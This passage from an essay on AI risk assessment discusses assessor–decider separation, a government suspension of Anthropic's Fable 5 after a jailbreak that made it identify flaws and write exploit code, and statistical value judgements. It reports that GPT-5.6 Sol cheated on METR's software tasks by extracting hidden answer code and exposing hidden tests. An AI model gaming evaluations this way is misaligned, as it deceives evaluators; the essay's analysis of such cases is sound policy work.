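The trial also supports the argument for contact. Seeing how few people were finishing, a decider might have asked the researchers to extend the trial or focus on partial progress. But if the researchers had changed the main measure after seeing which group was ahead, nobody could have trusted the result. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by registering the main measure before the trial and their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI. They could then include the combined analysis and openly label it as an addition.

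### "Cannot rule out"

A decision-maker who can't wait for better evidence can treat a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

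A precautionary classification like this reverses the burden of proof, so OpenAI's assessors didn't have to show that Astra was Critical before the controls applied. This weakens one of the pressures on assessors, because an executive who questions an alarming result only adds to the uncertainty that justifies the controls. It also suits a risk that arises during development, when waiting for a finished assessment would mean working with the model without the controls.

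But "cannot rule out" doesn't specify how likely the danger is. With weak evidence, an assessor can rarely rule anything out completely, so somebody has to choose how much doubt is enough. If Heron's assessors think there is a 2% chance that it has crossed a threshold, one company might see a reason for precaution where another would see a pass. The developer could avoid this ambiguity by having the assessors report the probability and deciding beforehand that, say, 10% is enough to trigger the controls. The right percentage depends partly on how harmful a mistake in each direction would be, which is for the decider to judge.

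A precautionary label can also discourage testing. Once Heron has the strictest safeguards, its developer has less reason to pay for a test that could only confirm they are necessary. If the safeguards are expensive, the developer may instead fund only tests likely to get them removed. OpenAI did reach a firmer conclusion about Astra, but it made the precautionary announcement, carried out the later assessment and decided on the release itself. Its announcement shows that an integrated developer can act cautiously when the evidence is weak, but not that it usually will.

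### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government acted on weak evidence against Fable 5, a model Anthropic had put on sale to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards to block dangerous requests. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

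Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

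That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export control law. It barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

#### What people knew and what they disputed

Both sides agreed that Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

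They disagreed about how much this mattered. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every other model it tested could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. Administration officials maintained that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous abilities. Two weeks after the order, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute.

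The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic did before the order. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had initially refused to do anything about the jailbreak. A source close to the company denied this, and Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Both sources on the alleged refusal are unnamed and have an interest in defending their side.

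#### Where was the assessment?

The government didn't publish an assessment with the order. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter lacked specifics and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a rule about foreign military intelligence without explaining which military uses he had in mind. The article also casts doubt on whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

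In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation" of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order.

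The Commerce Department formally had an assessor and a decider in different offices, but outsiders don't have the evaluation or its date, so they can't tell whether CAISI's findings led to the order. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were already unhappy about which foreign organisations had access to Mythos. This fits the worry that deciders who already want to act will read weak evidence as support for acting, though it doesn't show that the order was wrong.

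The government had also given up one way of getting stronger evidence. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that in January 2025 President Trump rescinded an order that included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect developers' own tests of their safeguards. Anthropic and the government tested Fable 5's safeguards together before its release, but nobody had agreed on what would happen if someone found a weakness afterwards.

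#### How it ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and trained a new filter with the government's help. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says the new filter stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

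According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. If so, CAISI's view of the old safeguards seems to conflict with an order to withdraw the model that used them. The two could still be consistent, since strong safeguards can have a gap, and CAISI may have done those tests after the order. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting praise, so CAISI's own account would be more useful.

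The episode ended because people kept talking, which supporters of integration could cite as evidence, but most of the reported talks were between the government and the company it was regulating. Those talks produced a technical fix but no public finding about the original danger, and Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release. He didn't explain what finding would lead the bureau to use them.

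Acting first has a reasonable defence. Officials had a report from a credible company about a model with hundreds of millions of potential users, and they could reverse a suspension more easily than a successful attack on a bank. But a suspension hurts people who use a model to fix security flaws, and the argument for acting quickly weakens with each day that officials could have used to examine the evidence. An emergency order could require the assessor to publish a short finding within a week, with sensitive details removed. The decider could keep the model offline in the meantime, but would have to explain any disagreement with the finding.

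CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a standing process to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other models and judge how serious they are. The process would inform the government's decision, but officials would still make it. If it had existed in June, officials might have learned within days whether weaker models could do the same things as Fable 5. They could still have suspended the model, but they would have needed better evidence than a disputed report to defend the decision.

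### When the next model is weeks away

Separate bodies lose time whenever they exchange questions. Suppose Heron's assessor and decider work for different organisations and need three days for each formal exchange. Five exchanges would take up half of a 30-day review. People in the same building could settle the same questions in five short meetings and use the time saved for testing.

Much of the delay in assessing AI is the same wherever the assessors work, because trials take time whoever runs them. Hong and colleagues ran an eight-week laboratory trial and published it in February 2026, six months after it ended. During the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers gave participants access to both, which kept the trial current but made it harder to connect the result to any particular model. They warn against using the result as an estimate of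 the worst that frontier AI could do.

An old result is still useful if people understand its limits. A decision-maker might treat the 1.4 result as a rough starting point for newer models without filters, assuming they are at least as helpful as the older ones. She couldn't apply it directly to a public model, because the safeguards might block most of the help that participants received. She would need to test those safeguards quickly, and slow exchanges with the assessor would do the most harm at this step. A separate organisation could run the long laboratory studies between releases without causing delays.

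Acting fast also has drawbacks when the decision-maker controls the assessment. On 12 June, officials went from a warning call to a global shutdown in about nine hours, but it took another 18 days to lift the controls. A slower first step might have saved time overall if it had produced a fix without a shutdown. It might also have left a dangerous gap open. The evidence is still disputed, so nobody outside the negotiations can say which was more likely.

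### Letting them talk, but keeping a record

Under a middle course, assessors and deciders could talk as often as they needed but would record what they discussed. The assessor would write down and date an estimate before hearing the decider's reaction. The decider could then add release options, move the deadline or ask how an assumption affected the result. If the estimate changed, the assessor would keep both versions and explain the change.

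In Heron's case, the record would include the original range of 20 to 120 attacks and the executive's request to recheck the two highest estimates. A reader would see that the team never rechecked the lowest ones. It would also include the executive's question about selling only to vetted customers, which led to a new and useful estimate. Both conversations would be allowed, but only the first would give a critic something to investigate.

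Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that this can work. On the second day, the researchers relaxed a requirement for moving on to later tasks because too few people were passing a basic skills test, and they reported the change. They also disclosed that the funders, one of which was an AI industry group, had commented on the design and had representatives on the board that authorised publication, so readers can judge whether that influence matters. A similar log for the Fable 5 order would show whether CAISI evaluated the jailbreak before the 1 p.m. call, afterwards or not at all. If parts of the log had to stay secret, Congress or an inspector general could still read it.

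People can evade a rule like this by using the phone. FDA staff failed to properly record many of their contacts with Biogen, even though the agency's credibility depended on those records. Scientists may also become more guarded if they expect a hostile lawyer to read every early guess, but a log that nobody outside the company can demand will have little effect on its executives. Recording only the questions, the estimates and the reasons for changing them would leave people some room to think aloud, but would make it easier to hide pressure in unrecorded conversations.

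A record also can't show unspoken pressure. An assessor employed by Heron's developer knows that her managers would like a lower number, and she may choose the middling assumption over the cautious one without being asked. An outside assessor whose funding and future access don't depend on that developer has less reason to do so. Recorded contact would therefore protect a separate assessor's estimate better than an employee's, while still letting the decider change the question when early results show it was the wrong one.

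## Which choices about acceptable risk hide inside a technical assessment?

Assessors make some choices by themselves, and they may not notice making all of them. A log of their conversations with deciders wouldn't show these choices, which can settle how much risk is acceptable before the decider opens the report. An honest assessor could defend either option in each row of this table.

| Choice | Makes Heron look safer | Makes Heron look more dangerous |
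|---|---|---|
| Harms in scope | Count attacks on companies only | Also count fraud against individuals |
| Comparison | Rival models already on sale | A world without AI |
| Capability threshold | 35 exercises out of 50 | 25 exercises out of 50 |
| Safety margin | Take the test score as it stands | Assume that skilled users will get more out of Heron than the testers did |
| Inconclusive result | "We found no significant effect" | "We can't rule out a large effect" |
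| Wording | "Low risk" | "A 3% chance each year of a billion-dollar attack" |

### How sure is sure enough?

An assessor who writes that a model is safe has decided that the evidence is strong enough to say so. Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the chance that such a conclusion is wrong. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Someone checking a drug for a lethal dose of poison should demand more certainty than someone checking belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that they wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

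Suppose that releasing a dangerous Heron would do 99 units of harm, and that holding back a harmless one would lose 1 unit of benefits. If the chance that Heron is dangerous is p, the expected loss is 99 × p from releasing it and 1 − p from holding it back. These are equal when p is 1%, so a decision-maker who wants to minimize expected loss should hold Heron back whenever p exceeds 1%. If a wrongful release is only 9 times as bad as a wrongful delay, the cut-off is 10%. If it is R times as bad, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + R).

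Suppose the assessors put the chance of danger at 5%. If the decider considers wrongly releasing Heron 99 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, releasing it has an expected loss of 4.95 units and holding it back has an expected loss of 0.95, so she should hold it back. If she considers wrongly releasing it only 9 times as bad, the expected loss from releasing it falls to 0.45 while the other stays at 0.95, so she should release it. Two deciders can therefore accept the same 5% and reach opposite decisions. If the assessors report "safe" or "unsafe" instead of 5%, they have chosen a ratio for the decider.

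#### "Just report the probability"

Scientists could avoid choosing an acceptable level of risk by reporting probabilities instead of verdicts. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that they should do this and leave the cut-off to whoever has to act. In his example, a doctor about to inoculate a child with polio vaccine needs to be surer that the batch contains no active virus than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey from it. One verdict on the batch cannot suit both of them, but each can apply their own cut-off to the same probability.

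Rudner had already answered this. A scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the claim that the probability is 5%, so she must have judged the evidence good enough for that claim. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept claims about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious against his view and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

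*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) gives a more practical reason why reporting probabilities isn't enough. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, and regulators came to rely on it heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers for the original study, for EPA in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted. The new count led Maine to relax its dioxin rules.

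A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless may leave the public exposed to a carcinogen, while one who calls them all cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Assessors can often keep such leanings from favouring one side by not telling the pathologist which animals received the chemical. That couldn't fully work in this case, because rats on the higher doses showed other signs of liver poisoning that a pathologist would recognise. The pathologist's choice was therefore already part of the data before anyone calculated a probability, and a regulator who received only the final figure couldn't reverse it.

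Assessors can expose some of these choices by running several models and showing how much the results differ. Brian MacGillivray recommended this in a 2019 defence of value-free risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, replied that someone still has to decide which models to run and how many.

They are right, but not every hidden choice affects the decision. Suppose reasonable choices could put the estimated chance that Heron is dangerous anywhere from 2% to 8%. A decider with a 1% cut-off will hold Heron back, and one with a 10% cut-off will release it. The assessors' choices can change the decision only if the cut-off falls between 2% and 8%. Jeffrey's advice doesn't remove values from the assessment, but it is still worth following because it leaves the most consequential choice, the cut-off, to the decider.

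Some engineers distrust probabilities altogether. Touzet and colleagues describe SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, which certifies a boat only on facts that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. It excludes probability estimates because nobody can verify them. This avoids arguments over figures such as 2% and 8%, but someone still has to choose which accidents the boat must survive, and if the Navy leaves one out, it accepts the risk of that accident without stating its probability.

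### Whose harms count?

Assessors choose which harms to study before they produce any statistics. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI focused on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, with some attention to persuasion and deception. They object that specialised thresholds for advanced and "at times futuristic" capabilities distract from the harm that current models do. They also think this focus lets the industry avoid responsibility for slower damage, such as large-scale discrimination.

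Their own list of risks changed with the people they consulted. A draft from November 2024 covered only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. After workshops and developments in EU policy, they added other harms, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. The final list still leaves out environmental damage.

The scope also determines whose knowledge an assessment draws on. Security engineers can design a hacking test, but they are unlikely to notice that an employer's use of Heron screens out disabled applicants. An employment lawyer or a rejected applicant might notice. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. They also relay a concern that letting developers choose and pay for outside assessors favours quick, quantitative methods over slower studies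 of how people and AI systems interact. An assessment can therefore leave out a harm because it takes too long to measure, even though nobody judged that harm acceptable.

There is still a good case for a narrow scope. Evaluators with ten days can't study the labour market. Courts can already compensate a rejected applicant under discrimination law, but they can't undo an epidemic. A narrow finding is also easier for others to check, and a wider scope can bring more value judgements into the assessment. Raman and colleagues include "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" in their definition of intolerable risk. Before testing Heron for that, an assessor would have to decide which changes were unwelcome, and to whom.

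A narrow scope seems defensible if the assessors list what they left out and someone else is responsible for examining the rest. It becomes a problem when a developer takes "we found no serious cyber or biological danger" to mean "safe".

### Compared with what?

Suppose Heron is estimated to add 50 successful attacks a year compared with a world without AI. A rival model already on sale might let criminals carry out 45 of those attacks anyway, in which case Heron would add only five.

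Developers use different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found them comparing new models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's. European transport regulation also uses a comparison, but it stops risk from rising by requiring that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If a rule instead lets each new AI model add a little risk, the increases accumulate. If ten companies in turn released models that each led to five more attacks a year than the one before, criminals would carry out 50 more attacks a year, though no assessor would have reported an increase of more than five.

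The smaller figure is still useful for deciding whether to release Heron. If criminals would switch to the rival, holding Heron back prevents five attacks, not 50. But a government deciding what rules the whole industry needs should care more about the 50. Assessors who report only one number have partly chosen whose decision to inform, but they can report both.

### What a threshold tolerates

A developer that sets a capability threshold also sets a tolerance for harm, usually without stating it. Raman and colleagues say that the evaluations used to set these thresholds can implicitly reflect a tolerance for risk, and don't necessarily replace estimates of risk.

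Heron's developer set its threshold at 25 exercises out of 50. Suppose the assessors' risk model implies that a model with that score would add 40 attacks a year, at $400,000 each. The developer has then agreed to accept almost $16 million of damage a year before it adds safeguards. If the number of criminals using AI doubles and the policy stays the same, the developer will be accepting almost $32 million, which is more than the $30 million it said it would tolerate.

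Thresholds are practical because a team can check a score in days, while an estimate of harm depends on guesses about criminals. A developer could keep the threshold and also publish how much harm it believes the threshold represents. Critics could then ask for a new threshold when the number of criminals changes.

Safety margins can also hide a choice about how much risk to accept. Raman and colleagues recommend "adequate" margins and want developers to err on the side of safety, but somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. Margins added at separate steps also multiply. If Heron's assessors make a cautious assumption at each of five steps, and each one doubles the estimate, the result is 32 times the central estimate, a margin that nobody chose. A decision-maker who doesn't know about it may add her own margin and reject a model she would have accepted on the central estimate. Toxicologists'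 traditional safety factor of 100 is at least visible, so people can argue about it.

Developers also have to decide how much total risk to accept, and a developer that never adds up its risks still accepts their total. Suppose the developer's limit is 1% a year for each type of risk, and Heron has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster through hacking, the same chance through biology and the same through loss of control. Heron meets every limit, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 3% a year. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' frameworks tend to judge risks one at a time, and that criteria for accepting them in combination are often absent or implicit. Adding risks up is hard when one is measured in dollars, another in deaths and a third in privacy violations.

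### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do software tasks by estimating its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

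METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that would reveal the hidden tests. METR therefore had to decide how to score a task the model had "completed" by breaking the rules.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
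|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | METR gave none |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. The lowest put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. The highest would mean it could do work that takes a person nearly seven weeks full-time.

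The most cautious way to score cheating depends on the risk being assessed. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol can do honest research should probably count cheating as failure, though the model might have solved some of those tasks without a shortcut. But someone worried about hacking has reason to treat a successful exploit as evidence of skill, and the standard method, which counts it as failure, gives them the least alarming score.

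METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, since a leap to 270 hours would have been extraordinary. But an argument from the trend is weakest when a model departs from it, which is when a warning would matter most. METR had to judge that the remaining chance of error was small enough, and someone who feared automated research more might have called the result inconclusive.

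Similar scoring choices could decide whether Heron crosses its threshold of half the exercises. Suppose Heron cheated in eight of its 31 successes. If the assessors count those eight as failures, it completed 23 of 50 exercises (46%) and is under the threshold. If they discard them, it completed 23 of 42 (55%) and is over. If they count them as successes, it completed 31 of 50 (62%) and is also over.

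### "No effect" and "low risk"

Scientists commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Douglas shows that in toxicology, where researchers usually test doses ten times apart, missing a real effect at one dose can make the official safe dose at least ten times too high.

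Larger studies reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats. With 50 animals at each dose, researchers can't detect a chemical that gives cancer to one extra animal in a hundred, so a finding of "no significant effect" doesn't rule out an effect of that size. The biology trial with 153 beginners also found no significant effect, but it had too few participants to rule out a small one.

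A single word can also hide a choice about acceptable risk. METR called an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a "low-risk incremental improvement". This judgment covered only two dangers, AI that automates AI research and AI that copies itself beyond human control, and METR gave the model a time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes. A reader who remembers only "low-risk" won't know which dangers METR considered or how likely they were, and may take the phrase as advice to release the model.

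According to Ziosi and colleagues, British nuclear regulators define an "unacceptable" risk of death as one above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and a "broadly acceptable" risk as one below 1 in a million. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers can either describe a risk as "moderate" or give ranges for its probability and for the damage in euros. The ranges are harder to produce and may look more precise than they are, but readers are less likely to interpret them differently.

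### Who should set the tolerance?

If assessors can't avoid value judgements, it matters whose values they use. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, a study of dioxin research, concludes that nobody can claim risk assessment is value-free and that the regulatory process must change to allow for this. Critics object that nobody elected the scientists. Hicks and colleagues accept this worry but think assessors can address it by using values the public has endorsed, for example through elected officials or a law that requires an agency to protect health, rather than their own.

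At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. Developers know their models best and can change a limit quickly, but they don't bear all the harm. Suppose a wrongful release is 99 times as bad for society as a wrongful delay, and Heron's developer expects to pay for a tenth of the damage through lawsuits and lost business. If it bears the full cost of a delay, its own ratio is about 10 to 1, so its cut-off is about 9%, while society's is 1%. Even honest executives could therefore choose a limit that is much too loose for everyone else.

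At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU announced that they also intended to define such limits. A regulator would consider harm to the public and could keep the numbers up to date, but it might be too strict, as critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been. A legislature has a better claim to decide how much danger the public should bear, but legislators tend to use words such as "reasonable" or "significant" and let someone else set the number.

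Members of the public could also deliberate about the limit. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with many kinds of stakeholders, and Touzet and colleagues leave risk tolerance to policymakers and democratic deliberation. A citizens' panel could discuss how long a delay to a useful medical tool they would accept in return for a lower chance of an epidemic. The panel would struggle to choose between a chance of one in a million and one in ten million, and the organisers could influence the answer by whom they invited and how they worded the question.

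The most defensible arrangement is probably for a legislature to set the general level of acceptable risk after such consultation and for a regulator to turn it into thresholds. Developers could be stricter but not looser. They would still make most decisions about particular models, but they wouldn't choose the standard others use to judge them.

### Bringing the choices into the open

Written instructions can settle many of these choices before anyone knows which result they will favour, as Codex's risk assessment policy does for food. METR had such a rule for cheating, which produced the 11.3-hour figure. Following the rule protected METR from suspicion that it had picked a convenient score, but METR didn't trust the result because the rule was applied to far more cheating than usual. Instructions should therefore let assessors depart from them openly. Whoever writes the instructions also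 makes choices that assessors would otherwise make, so a developer shouldn't write them alone.

Showing results under several assumptions works better when something unexpected happens. Because METR published all three figures, readers could see that the scoring mattered more than almost anything else in the measurement. But the six choices in the table at the start of this section, with two options each, produce 64 combinations. That would be too many versions of the Heron assessment to read, and a decider could quote whichever suited her. Assessors could instead report a main result and only the alternatives that would change the decision. To do this, they need to know the decider's cut-off, or to show results for several cut-offs if she hasn't chosen one.

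Neither of these remedies makes the decider explain why she accepts the risk, but a separate published statement of acceptability would. If Heron's developer accepts the 5% estimate and releases the model anyway, readers who assume it wants to minimize expected loss can infer that it considers a wrongful release at most 19 times as bad as a wrongful delay. If the release risks thousands of deaths and the delay would cost three weeks of sales, most people outside the company would disagree with that ratio, and they could say so without disputing the test results.

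The statement would be of little use if the developer could write only that its assessors had found the risk acceptable. Assessors can prevent this by reporting the 5%, the range around it and the choices behind it, without calling the risk acceptable. The developer would then have to state in its own name that 5% was low enough.
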